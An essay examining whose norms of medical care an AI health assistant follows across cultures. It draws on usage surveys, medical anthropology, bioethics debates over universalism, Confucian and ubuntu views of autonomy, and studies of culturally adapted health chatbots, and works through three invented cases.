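# Whose norms of appropriate care should an AI assistant follow across cultures

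## The question and three cases

People all over the world ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude what a symptom might mean, how to prepare a remedy, what a hospital letter says, and how to look after a parent who can no longer live alone. Societies disagree about what good care is in these situations. They disagree about who should hear a diagnosis, who should decide about treatment, what children owe their parents, and how much weight a grandmother's remedy deserves next to a doctor's prescription, as well as about which drug works.

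An assistant that answers a health question cannot stay out of these disagreements, because its answer involves at least three choices: what to recommend (a herb, a clinic, both, or waiting a day), whom to treat as the person who decides (the user, the patient the user is writing about, or a family acting together), and what to leave out. Refusing to answer is also a choice. Each choice follows a norm, meaning an expectation that some group shares about what people ought to do. If a user asks for a recipe and the assistant supplies only the recipe, the user's request has determined the answer. If the assistant adds a paragraph on when to see a doctor, it is applying a medical norm that the user did not ask for.

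An AI assistant can follow someone's norms of care even if it has no values of its own, because people made the choices that shape its answers. In the same way, a hospital consent form has a line for the patient's signature and none for the eldest son's because its designer chose that. An assistant's designers are the company that trains it and, less directly, the many people whose writing went into the training. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots in the journal BMJ Open, in which the researchers wrote that chatbots are not "able to make ethical or value-based judgments". They tested models from February 2025, which are long out of date, but even if the remark still holds, the designers' choices still determine whose norms an assistant follows. The audit's raters also applied a norm when they scored the answers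 against scientific consensus. That norm is hard to object to for questions about vaccines or stem cells, two of the subjects the audit covered, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to tell a mother that she has cancer.

### How many people ask

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published the largest counts. According to its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, sends a message about healthcare every week, and more than 40 million do so every day. Healthcare accounts for over 5% of all messages. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found a larger share in 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. One in ten was mainly about health and medicine, more than for any other subject. Both figures can be right, because the first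 is a share of messages worldwide and the second is a share of conversations in one country. In the Rutgers study, the share rises to about one in eight at five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* put the share of American adults who use chatbots this way at 34% in June 2026. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from roughly 17% two years earlier. In Pew's survey, the share was 56% among Asian Americans (the survey reached only those who speak English), 39% among Hispanic, 35% among Black and 29% among White adults. Younger people and graduates use chatbots more, which may explain part of the gap. Still, even an assistant with only American users would serve many families with roots in Asia or Latin America.

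Outside the United States, the evidence is patchier. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 16 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. On average, 35% said they use AI to manage their health, with country figures ranging from 19% to 65%. Of these users, 78% had asked for treatment suggestions and 68% had turned to AI when they could not reach a health professional. According to The Hitavada's *India tops global AI health adoption at 85%* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group survey found higher rates: 85% in India, 50% in the United States and 43% in the United Kingdom. But that survey covered AI-powered health tools in general, not only chatbots.

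Willingness follows a similar pattern. *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (CUNY SPH, 2026) summarises a survey of 31,000 adults in 30 countries, led by the City University of New York's public health school. More than 75% of respondents in China, India, Pakistan and Indonesia said they would be likely to accept AI-generated health information, compared with fewer than half in France, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Japan.

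Both Edelman and the New York researchers surveyed people online, though, so they missed everyone who is offline. Figures from Nigeria suggest how much this can matter. A Google and Ipsos survey found that 88% of Nigerian adults had used a chatbot for some purpose, according to WeeTracker's *AI Is Eating Nigeria Faster Than Expected Amid Comforts And Concerns* (2026). Obiajunwa, Firimotobou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 249 pregnant women face to face, in English or Igbo, at a hospital in the south-east for *Awareness, Use, and Perceived Accuracy of Generative AI Tools among Antenatal Patients*. Only 32.1% had heard of ChatGPT or a similar tool, and 10% (25 women) had ever asked one about health. Patients at one hospital don't represent all of Nigeria, and the questions differed, but the findings cast doubt on the claim that "everyone" in poorer countries now asks a chatbot first.

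Most people on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use a language other than English, and the number of users is growing fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI data reported in *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026). For some people, AI advice also replaces a medical visit. In a US Gallup survey, 14% of those who had recently used AI for health said they had skipped seeing a provider because of its advice.

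### Terms from anthropology and medical ethics

Biomedicine is the medicine that most medical schools teach, and it is based on biology and clinical trials. Some writers call it Western or allopathic medicine, but "Western" is a poor label because hospitals in Lagos, Seoul and São Paulo practise it too. Traditional medicine covers healing practices that grew out of a community's own history, such as herbal remedies, Ayurveda in India or traditional Chinese medicine. India and China train and license traditional practitioners alongside doctors, and many patients see both for the same complaint.

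Medical anthropologists, who study how people in different societies understand and handle sickness, distinguish disease from illness. Disease is what has gone wrong in the body, such as a parasite in the blood, a tumour or a blocked artery. Illness is the experience of being unwell, which includes what people feel and fear, what they have to give up, and what their relatives and neighbours make of it. Either can occur without the other. People with high blood pressure often don't feel unwell, while some people are ill for years and no doctor finds a disease.

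Culture can change an illness, as the patient experiences it, even where the disease looks the same. In the early 1980s Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, examined 100 patients in the Chinese province of Hunan whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, a supposed weakness of the nerves. The patients complained mostly of headaches, poor sleep and tiredness. Kleinman found that most of them met the American criteria for major depression. Anyone who decides which condition the patients "really" had is siding with either the Chinese doctors' diagnosis or the American criteria.

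In such cases, people differ in what Kleinman calls their explanatory models, which are their own accounts of what an illness is, what caused it and what should be done about it. A full model covers what caused the trouble, why it started when it did, what it is doing to the body, how serious it is and how long it will last, and what treatment it calls for. These beliefs are connected. A man who thinks his fever comes from working too long in the sun will want rest and something cooling, while a doctor who suspects a parasite will want a blood test. Doctors have explanatory models too, and Kleinman devised interview questions that clinicians could use to learn the patient's.

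An explanatory model is specific to one person and one bout of sickness. It draws on the general beliefs of a culture, but nobody can infer it from a person's nationality. A mother and son may hold different models of her cough. This matters for AI systems, which often have only a language or the name of a city to go on.

Medical ethics has its own standard vocabulary, which comes from the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) set out four principles:

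- Autonomy is a person's standing to make decisions about his or her own life and body. In practice it requires doctors to inform patients and ask for their consent.
- Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good.
- Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm the patient.
- Justice requires a fair distribution of care, and of its costs and risks.

Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the four principles. Each principle binds unless it conflicts with another, and then someone has to weigh the two in the case at hand. Much of the disagreement between cultures is about this weighing. A daughter who wants to keep bad news from her father may care about his autonomy and still think the shock would harm him more than knowing would help him. The doctor can accept all four principles and still conclude that the father should be told. Cultures also disagree more deeply about whether autonomy always belongs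 to a single individual, and the four principles do not settle that either.

### The cases

Three invented cases make the question concrete. In each, an adult writes to a general-purpose assistant, and no doctor is in the conversation.

In Case A, a man in Lagos writes, in English, that he has had a fever for two days and asks how to prepare bitter leaf tea. Bitter leaf is a shrub that Nigerians cook in soup and also brew as a remedy for fever. He does not ask whether the tea works, mention a malaria test, or say whether he means to take the tea instead of medicine or along with it. He may well have malaria, which can kill within days if untreated. Malaria made up 66.8% of the illnesses that people reported in a Nigerian household survey, and typhoid was next at 18.4%, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

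In Case B, a son uploads his mother's scan report, which is in English and says she probably has cancer. He asks the assistant to translate it into the language she reads and leave out the word cancer. Ethicists call this nondisclosure, which means keeping a diagnosis or prognosis from the patient, usually at the family's request. The mother is of sound mind. The assistant can't tell from the conversation whether she wants to know, and she will have no way to tell that the translation is incomplete. The request for a translation is ordinary, since 78% of the people in Edelman's survey who manage their health with AI use it to help interpret test results.

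In Case C, an eldest daughter looks after her father, who has dementia, can no longer reliably say what he wants, and left no written instructions. She asks whether she may move him into a care home, although her brothers and aunts insist that he belongs at home with his children. She names no country or religion. The only hint of her culture is that she calls herself the eldest daughter, which implies a duty in some families but only birth order in others. Her "may" is also ambiguous, because she could be asking about the law, about right and wrong, or for somebody's permission.

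### Four answers

One view is that the assistant should apply the same standard of care to everyone, so that a man in Lagos and a man in Oslo with the same symptoms and risks get the same advice. Another is that good care is what the user's community takes it to be, so the assistant should answer as a well-informed member of that community would. On a more individualist view, the assistant should follow the user's wishes and leave culture aside unless the user brings it up. Finally, the assistant could lay out a range of views within limits that hold for everybody. This is close to what AI researchers call pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of averaging those values into one set.

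## One standard of care for everyone

Universalists hold that doctors owe every patient the same care, whatever the patient's country, religion or language, and that an assistant giving medical advice should follow the same rule. They accept that culture affects how a doctor breaks bad news, who sits in the room and how long the conversation takes, but they think it doesn't change what the doctor owes the patient.

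The argument for a single standard has three steps. Diseases and drugs act the same way in all human bodies, so what is true of a treatment in one country is true in another. People everywhere have an interest in not being deceived or harmed. And anyone who accepts a lower standard for some group of patients, even out of respect for their culture, is neglecting them.

### Bodies, interests and equal treatment

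The malaria parasite destroys red blood cells in Lagos just as it does in Oslo. Bodies do vary in ways that affect treatment. Primaquine, a malaria drug, can destroy the red blood cells of people with an inherited enzyme deficiency that is common in parts of Africa and Asia. But doctors should therefore test people for the deficiency before giving them the drug, and universalists can apply that rule everywhere.

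Angell and Kassirer (1998), then editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, argued in their editorial *Alternative Medicine* that all remedies should meet the same standard. "There cannot be two kinds of medicine", they wrote of conventional and alternative medicine. What matters is whether researchers have tested a remedy adequately, not where it comes from. People used purple foxglove for dropsy (a build-up of fluid, often from a failing heart) and cinchona bark for fever long before chemists extracted digitalis from foxglove and quinine from cinchona. Two months later, Fontanarosa and Lundberg (1998) made the same point in *Alternative Medicine Meets Science*, writing that whether a therapy is "Eastern" or "Western" is largely irrelevant.

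Angell and Kassirer are scathing about alternative medicine, but their test applies to hospitals too. They admit that many conventional treatments have never been rigorously tested, and say the difference is that scientists regard this as a failing to put right. They also think most untested herbal remedies are probably harmless. They worry about contamination (one man got lead poisoning from an Indian herbal remedy for his diabetes) and about someone with a serious illness trying a remedy first and seeing a doctor too late, as the man in Case A might.

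But their rule has a gap, because "untested" covers both remedies that would fail a trial and remedies that nobody has paid to test. In 1993 the US government's Office of Alternative Medicine awarded 30 research grants. Almost six years later, Angell and Kassirer could find only nine published papers from those grants. Five were in journals that Harvard's medical library didn't carry, and none of the other four was a controlled trial. They count this against alternative medicine, but it also means the remedies were still neither proven nor refuted. An assistant that follows the rule honestly has to tell users which remedies have failed a trial and which have never had one.

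The claim about shared interests is philosophical. Since the 1994 edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress have derived their four principles from what they call the common morality, the universal morality that all morally committed people accept. Before that, they argued mainly that rival ethical theories converge on the same principles. Annoni (2026) traces the idea of a common morality to the philosopher Bernard Gert, one of their toughest critics. *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* quotes the 2013 edition, which describes norms "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact".

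In *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp (2016) says the common morality includes rules against killing and causing pain or distress, and rules that require people to prevent harm, rescue those in danger, tell the truth and look after the young and the dependent. Societies disagree about what counts as theft or when someone may break a promise, but Beauchamp treats these as disagreements about details and exceptions. He knows of no study that found a society rejecting the rules themselves, though he also says nobody has really studied the question.

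Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, made the best-known case against ethical relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the society. In *Against Relativism* (1999), she argued that universal principles need not be absolute, so one principle can take different forms in different places. Laurie and Grodin (2000), in a review of the book, report that she found respect for persons in most of the cultures she discusses. She also argued that without general principles, nobody can systematically justify judgments about cultural practices, including the judgment that a society has improved. The reviewers' own example of a practice that outsiders hesitate to judge is female genital cutting, which an estimated 85 to 115 million women had undergone by then.

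In *Ethical Relativism in a Multicultural Society*, Macklin warns that too much tolerance of a patient's cultural beliefs can harm the patient, including in ordinary clinics. She appeals to justice as equality against the idea that doctors must respect every belief of every group. Suppose an assistant warns a man in Oslo who has just returned from Lagos about malaria, but gives a man in Lagos only a recipe for herbal tea because it is part of his culture. The second answer may be more respectful, but without the warning the man in Lagos may die. The central argument of *Ethical universality in medicine* (Samprón, Balak and colleagues, 2026) is that patients aren't equals if a doctor's duties vary with their culture.

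Relativists often appeal to the variety of moral beliefs in the world, but Mbugua (2012) objects that disagreement between societies doesn't show that each of them is right. In *Common Morality, Human Rights, and Multiculturalism in Japanese and American Bioethics*, Beauchamp adds that anyone who says we ought to respect other cultures is relying on a universal norm. I think that is right, but a defender of community norms can accept this one universal norm and still reject a detailed universal code of medical ethics.

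### What an assistant would do

For an assistant, the position means the same facts, the same warnings and the same rights for the patient in every language. Many researchers who test medical AI already assume something like it. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, describe the usual method: researchers translate exam questions, keep the original answers as the correct ones, and count any difference between languages as the model's error. (The doctors and language-technology researchers they surveyed were divided on whether answers should be the same in every language.)

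The same standard can lead to different answers. A universalist assistant would tell the man in Lagos to get a malaria test without delay, but might tell a man in Oslo who hasn't travelled to rest and watch his symptoms, because malaria is common in Lagos and practically absent from Oslo. It would give the Lagos warning in Yoruba as well as in English. It could also supply the recipe for the tea, since universalism doesn't forbid traditional remedies in themselves.

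Samprón and colleagues allow for poverty in the same way. In one of their cases, a young man has an unstable spinal fracture, and the hospital lacks the implants for the standard operation. The surgeons relieve the pressure on his spinal cord, realign the bones, and keep him in bed. Several weeks later, his family and community have raised the money for the implants, and the surgeons complete the treatment. On the universalist account, the surgeons had the same duty to do their best for him as they would have had in a rich hospital. An assistant could likewise adjust its advice for a user who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic, as long as it says plainly what the better treatment would be.

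Their other case is closer to Case B. A 25-year-old immigrant is losing her sight to a brain tumour, and a male relative insists that all information go to him and refuses surgery on her behalf. The surgeon uses a translation device to offer her the information directly. Once she understands her condition, she chooses to let the relative handle the communication, and the surgeon accepts this because the choice was hers.

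The assistant has no such opportunity in Case B, because the son's mother isn't in the conversation. A universalist assistant would refuse to remove the word "cancer" from the report and pass the result off as a translation. It could offer the son a complete translation and help him gently ask his mother how much she wants to know. Universalism offers the daughter in Case C much less. Beauchamp's list includes looking after dependent people, but that rule doesn't settle whether a daughter has to do it herself or may leave it to a care home.

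The universalist can also cite international agreement. In October 2005 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation, as *Human Rights and Cultural Diversity in UNESCO Bioethics* recounts. Under Article 12, people should respect cultural diversity, but they may not invoke it to infringe human dignity, human rights or the declaration's other principles. Samprón and colleagues read the article as a rejection of relativism, and cite it alongside Article 6.3, under which a community's authority cannot replace the individual's consent.

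If the mother in Case B has a right to her diagnosis, then under Article 12 her son cannot cite custom to override that right. But the article does not settle whether she has the right, or whether she can leave the matter to her son without ever saying so.

### Facts, outcomes and autonomy

People who argue about universalism often treat three separate claims as one: that medical facts are the same everywhere, that people everywhere should weigh the outcomes of treatment in the same way, and that autonomy comes first everywhere. A person can accept the first and reject the other two.

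A single standard is easiest to defend for facts. If an assistant gave Hindi and English speakers different maximum doses of paracetamol, for the same bodies and the same tablets, at least one answer would be wrong. Bui and colleagues cite how a drug works in the body as an example of knowledge that should carry over between languages, and contrast it with screening advice, which can legitimately differ between countries.

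Weighing outcomes is harder. In an invented example, 15 of 100 older women with thin bones would break a bone in the next ten years, and a drug would reduce that to 10 if all of them took it. Five women would avoid a fracture, while the other 95 would take pills for a decade with no effect on whether they break a bone. A trial can establish the size of this benefit, but not whether it justifies the side effects, expense and bother.

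Official guidelines for osteoporosis, the disease that makes bones thin and brittle, differ between rich countries even though researchers in those countries can read the same studies. Bui and colleagues compared the American guideline with the one for German-speaking countries. Both aim to find patients whose risk of fracture is high enough to need treatment. Doctors in the United States combine a bone density measurement with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. Doctors in German-speaking countries use a more detailed tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. The same woman could therefore get a different estimate of her risk in Vienna than in Boston. Bui and colleagues conclude that social and economic conditions and subjective preferences shape guidelines, as well as evidence.

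This is a modest example. Bui and colleagues call the differences "not fundamental", and the dispute about which tool predicts fractures better is partly factual, so more data could settle that part. Still, the universalist can't simply tell an assistant to follow the medical consensus, because here there are two official versions of it. An assistant that gave the woman in Vienna the American advice would be following an American norm, even if the advice was well referenced.

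A single standard of care raises few problems when the stakes are high and the burden is small. Almost anyone would accept a blood test to avoid dying of a treatable fever, so the assistant can warn the man in Lagos without first finding out how his community weighs risks. It has less justification for skipping that step when chemotherapy might add three months to a patient's life and make those months miserable.

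Beauchamp and Childress don't rank their principles, and they give forced isolation to protect public health as a case where autonomy has to yield. Beauchamp knows of only one person who ranks autonomy first, the British ethicist Raanan Gillon. So critics who reject universalism for putting individual choice above everything else are attacking a position that its most influential defenders don't hold.

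However, that defence doesn't resolve Case B, where the son can appeal to the rule against causing distress and the doctor to the rule about telling the truth. The theory doesn't include a universal ranking of these rules. Beauchamp and Childress accept this. They call working out a principle's detailed content "specification", and allow it to differ between societies. An assistant's designers would still have to choose a specification before the assistant could answer the son.

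### Whether the principles are American

The bioethicist Søren Holm argued that Beauchamp and Childress had built their theory from only part of American common morality, so it might not transfer to other societies. In a passage that Beauchamp quotes, Holm allows that the four principles may point to important parts of morality in all cultures. He objects that Beauchamp and Childress also fixed the content of each principle without warning that it might be valid only for the United States.

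Beauchamp replies that he and Childress have always let specifications vary, so he and Holm agree on that point. He adds that if he and Childress did get the principles wrong, the mistake would count against their theory but leave open whether other universal principles exist. This is fair, but it doesn't help an assistant's designers much, because they need to know which principles are universal.

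Beauchamp's better reply, drawn from his comparison of Japan and the United States, is that informed consent was new to Americans too. The term dates only from the 1950s. In a US survey published in 1970, half the doctors thought it medically proper to remove a woman's breast with no authorisation beyond the general consent form she had signed on admission. American doctors changed their minds mostly between 1972 and 1980. Japanese practice changed later and very fast. In one study, doctors told 27% of cancer patients their diagnosis in 1993 and 71% in 1998. It is harder to see respect for a patient's decisions as simply an expression of American culture when American medicine went without it for so long.

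Beauchamp's evidence is mixed. In a 2005 study of trainee doctors, 76% of the Japanese and 18% of the Americans said they had sometimes deceived patients at the family's request. He stresses that many of the Japanese doctors felt guilty about it. But 45% of them felt guilty always or most of the time when they concealed a diagnosis, compared with 61% of the Americans, and I think he understates the fourfold gap in practice. The convergence in the 1990s is also ambiguous. Japanese doctors may have recognised something already in their own morality, or they may have adopted a foreign idea, and we can't determine which from disclosure rates.

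Some evidence also comes from Europe. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* concludes that the four principles apply to biomedical practice in Denmark, which counts against Holm's doubts about continental Europe. Denmark is not a very demanding test, though, and the researchers wanted similar studies in Asia and southern Europe before calling the principles cross-cultural.

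Researchers can test a drug like quinine in a trial, but there is no agreed trial for a moral principle. This is a problem for a reply that a universalist could make to Holm in the spirit of Angell and Kassirer, that the four principles' origin with two professors in Washington matters no more than quinine's origin in the bark of a South American tree. Macklin largely assumes that her universals are valid, and Laurie and Grodin, who are sympathetic to her, regret that she doesn't defend them. Samprón and colleagues object that counting how many people accept a norm doesn't show it is valid either, because a widely held belief can be wrong.

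Samprón and colleagues propose something closer to a test. They start from the equal worth of patients and treat ethical rules as conjectures, which doctors should keep only as long as the rules survive criticism. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, required voluntary consent for research after the exposure of abuses in human experiments. On this reading, autonomy gained its place in medical ethics because patients came to harm without it, and its value doesn't depend on which country wrote it down first. This history gives the strongest support for autonomy in cases of research and coercion, and less support when a family keeps a diagnosis from a patient out of love. A hospital that always spoke to the family first would be treating all its patients equally, so equality alone doesn't show that it should speak to the patient first. To show that, a universalist needs evidence of what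 patients want and how they fare under each practice.

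## The norms of the user's community

People who think an assistant should follow the norms of the user's community object that asking what patients want already assumes the patient's wishes are the ones that count. In many families a serious illness is a matter for the whole family, and a doctor who takes the sick person aside for a private talk is applying one society's idea of good care. *Bioethical concerns are global, bioethics is Western* calls modern bioethics "an agent of moral imperialism" in other cultures and argues that a global bioethics will succeed only to the extent that it is local.

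People who think an assistant should follow the norms of the user's community disagree with universalists mostly about who should hear medical news, who should decide, and how to talk about what may go wrong. Both sides can agree that malaria drugs work the same way in Lagos as elsewhere.

### Two principles of autonomy

Beauchamp and Childress treat respect for autonomy as one principle that societies may specify differently. The Confucian philosopher Ruiping Fan (1997), in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, denies that there is any shared "abstract content" to specify. He describes two principles of autonomy. Under the Western principle, individuals decide for themselves, their good depends on their own view of it, and independence is worth promoting. Under the East Asian principle, Fan says, the family decides, a person's good is objective, and the value to promote is "harmonious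 dependence".

The parts of each principle support one another. If a woman's good depends on her own preferences, she is the best judge of it. If her good is objective, such as freedom from pain and a calm old age among her children, her children can know it too, and may judge it better than she can while she is ill and frightened. On this second account, the family isn't overriding her autonomy, because the autonomous unit is the family, including her.

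*Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* defends the single principle, arguing that specification can make room for family-based decisions. This works well when the patient wants her relatives to decide. For example, the woman with the brain tumour delegated her own authority when she let a male relative handle the communication. But on Fan's principle, the final authority belongs to patient and family together, so she would have no individual authority to delegate.

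The two views would lead to different answers if the mother in Case B asked the assistant herself what her scan showed. If her family's role rests on her consent, the assistant should tell her. On Fan's principle, her asking is not enough to decide whether it should. So Fan is right that the disagreement is about more than details.

His principle still supports the son less than he might hope, because the son is only one member of the family. The assistant can't know what the son's father or sisters think, or whether his mother told them all years ago that she would want the truth. A hospital doctor could call the relatives together and ask.

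Other scholars of Confucianism think Fan has misread the tradition. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that the classical ideal of harmony is peaceful cooperation between people with different moral personalities, who don't have to agree. If so, a procedure that aims at family agreement would work against harmony. In Taiwan, *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy") welcomes including the family in the idea of autonomy, but warns that family determination may favour patriarchal power and put undue pressure on patients. Its author sits on a hospital ethics committee that reviews transplants from living donors. Although many scholars describe Taiwanese society as family-centred, the committee checks that each donor can decide rationally as an individual and that nobody has obviously coerced them.

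### Ubuntu and consent

In southern Africa, the comparable idea is ubuntu, the view that people become fully human through their relationships with others. Akpa-Inyang and Chima (2021), in *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent*, quote the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who wrote that the community defines a person, not "some isolated static quality of rationality, will, or memory". If he is right, a consent form with room for only one signature leaves out the community that defines the person signing it. The Yoruba of south-west Nigeria have a similar maxim, which *Relative solidarity* translates as "people are my clothes".

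Relatives in Tanzania usually bring the patient to hospital and pay for the treatment, so staff find it hard to withhold the diagnosis from them, according to *Moral challenges and understanding of clinical ethics in Tanzanian hospitals*.

Akpa-Inyang and Chima interviewed 12 biomedical researchers at a South African university. Most said that informed consent was hard to put into practice in African settings. But the interviewees were researchers talking mainly about research, so we can't infer from the study what patients want from their doctors. Some of the barriers they described, such as language and poor schooling, are reasons to explain things more clearly and are irrelevant to whose consent is required. Akpa-Inyang and Chima recommend keeping informed consent but basing it on the duties that people owe one another, such as gratitude and keeping promises.

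Philosophers disagree about how much room ubuntu leaves for the individual. *Autonomy of the child in the South African context* distinguishes radical communitarians, who think the community wholly absorbs the person, from moderates, who think people keep their autonomy within it. Metz, a philosopher in Johannesburg, holds that his African moral theory entails a right to informed consent, as Western theories apparently do. Ruth Macklin and Cheryl Macpherson then asked what difference the African theory makes if it reaches the same conclusion. One possible answer is that the reason behind a right affects how people honour it. Someone who values consent for the sake of relationships will also care whether mother and son are still speaking after she learns the truth.

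Oyowe doubts that Metz can derive individual rights from a theory that puts communal goods first. An assistant's designers therefore couldn't simply tell it to "follow ubuntu", because Metz's version would give it strong grounds for refusing to deceive the mother, while a radical version might favor granting her son's request. In *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, Andanda and Düwell (2024) question whether the contrast between the two is sound.

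### When a warning does harm

The best-known evidence that full disclosure can itself be harmful comes from a study on the Navajo reservation in Arizona, which the physician Joseph Carrese and the anthropologist Lorna Rhodes published in the medical journal JAMA in 1995. They interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, including patients and traditional healers, about how to discuss bad news. Eight of them worked in biomedical healthcare, according to the summary in the Catholic Health Association's *Trends and Ideas*.

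Navajo informants told Carrese and Rhodes that people should think and talk positively, or "in the Beauty Way", because speaking of a bad outcome can bring it about. The researchers asked 22 of them about advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Nineteen considered such planning a dangerous violation of Navajo values. A federal law, the Patient Self-Determination Act, encourages this planning, but Indian Health Service policy is to respect tribal beliefs in conversations about death.

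A Navajo nurse said that a surgeon explaining the risks of a heart operation to her father gave the routine warning that he might not wake up. Her father took this as something close to a death sentence and never agreed to the operation. Even a universalist who denies that words cause deaths has to count this as a harm, because a warning meant to help him choose deterred him from a treatment he may have needed.

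But Carrese and Rhodes recorded what people believed and did not compare how patients fared with and without such warnings. Their findings also don't show whether the problem is the information or how it is given. In *Living with Rheumatic Heart Disease*, researchers from the Yolŋu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, ask clinicians to give people the information they need in a way that makes them feel good, so that the choice remains theirs. An assistant could do the same for many users by starting with what helps and listing complications only if they ask.

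Following the norms of the user's community has limits. In *Integrating Primary Care Services into a Rural Behavioral Health Facility*, someone at a clinic in northern Arizona suggests asking Native American patients whether they struggle with daily life, instead of whether they have had suicidal thoughts. Patients may well find that easier to answer, but the question is vaguer, and a person planning suicide could answer it truthfully without revealing the plan.

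### What people in Latin America asked for

*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes eight workshops held in 2024 to learn what a health chatbot would have to understand about its users. The 108 participants were Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina, London and Cardiff. Some groups consisted of health and computing professionals and others of local residents. Participants made up stories about line drawings of people talking, which let them use their own experience without revealing it. Later they tried a chatbot that played a character from their story.

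People repeatedly mentioned the family, often as a single unit with the patient. A resident of Lima said that clinic staff turn away older people who come alone, asking them, "Don't you have children?" But patients also differed in how much they wanted to be told. A professional in Córdoba said that some want to know everything, while others ask the doctor to tell them only what to do.

Peters and colleagues call their framework "pluriversal", after the idea of a world in which many worlds fit. Its three circles are the individual, the individual's relationships, and the wider setting, which includes health services, transport and the economy. They give the example of a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose house in Cuba has regular power cuts and no window glass. The user would feel that the chatbot knew nothing about life there, even though the mistake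 is about money and electricity. A universalist could easily accept this part of the framework.

Conflicts within the family are harder to resolve. Women in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, described moving in with their husbands' parents, who may see no need for a health centre when a baby is due. Participants there also said that husbands and in-laws often don't let women see a doctor. The framework by Peters and colleagues includes power and discrimination as a theme across all three circles, but a designer could take every item in it into account and still not know whether the chatbot should side with the daughter-in-law or her husband's parents.

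The researchers did not build or test a chatbot based on the framework. They also held every workshop in Spanish, although Peru alone has 48 Indigenous languages, so they probably missed some of the people whose norms are furthest from an assistant's training data.

### A chatbot that talks like a neighbour

Following local norms may include making the assistant sound local. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are women from the villages they serve, and their job includes persuading families to use vaccines and clinics.

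The researchers showed the ASHAs mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. One was neutral, one reported what most ASHAs nearby do, one described what a particular fellow ASHA had done, and one spoke for the health department. Each woman compared the chatbots two at a time, then read four answers, about half of them wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Others were about situations where official advice clashes with village life.

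| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Wrong advice accepted, routine questions | Wrong advice accepted, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 11 | 9.1% | 7.1% |

The women liked the fellow ASHA best and caught almost none of her mistakes. They liked the health department least, but accepted about nine in ten of its right answers and only about one in twelve of its wrong ones. Several said the official tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

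These percentages are based on small numbers. The women accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from the fellow ASHA and 2 of 25 from the health department. The gap is still very large, but it comes from static pictures of single answers, and nobody knows whether it would last through weeks of real conversation.

In the contested cases, "wrong" meant contrary to official training. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic or hospital and her family resists. The answer counted as right was to keep counselling for it, even after the family refused. A worker who accepted the wrong answer, which was to stop, may have been following a local norm about families, and whether to follow such norms is what's in dispute. Wadhwa and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think ASHAs trust their peers to know what a village will accept. That explanation doesn't apply to the routine questions, where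 the women accepted 18 of the fellow ASHA's 20 wrong answers.

The experiment varied the voice and kept the advice the same, so it can't show whether an assistant should follow local norms. It does give a good reason not to pose as a local. The researchers invented the fellow ASHA and the statistics about nearby workers, and told participants so afterwards. A real colleague who gives bad advice has to see the family again the next week, and people trust her partly for that reason. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that a chatbot could use a friendly voice while a worker is exploring a subject and switch to an official one, citing the guideline, for doses and referrals.

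### Who speaks for a community

An assistant's designers have to get a community's norms from somebody. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher at Stanford, says in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that anyone who claims rights for a cultural group must consult its women, and that elders or men alone should not represent it. She points out that, as of 2001, governments had claimed more exemptions from the convention on discrimination against women than from any other human rights document, mostly on cultural or religious grounds. She found no cultural exemptions from the convention on racial discrimination.

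Okin also wanted to hear from young women separately. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she argues that older women are less likely to want change, because they have lived by the rules all their lives and owe some of their standing to passing them on. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha wrote that this "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'", and complained that Okin ignored the debates that activists from minorities were already having. Okin replied that she wanted people to hear those activists.

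Okin was writing about legal rights, which a chatbot can't grant, but her objection also applies to any developer that asks community leaders what good care is, or learns it from what the community's more powerful members have written. If a young woman in Huancayo asks whether to have her baby at home, an assistant built that way may give her the answer her mother-in-law would give.

Bhabha's point is a fair reply, since the young woman belongs to the community too and her objections are part of its culture. But if a community's norms include the arguments against them, the assistant can no longer decide what to say by following the community's norms.

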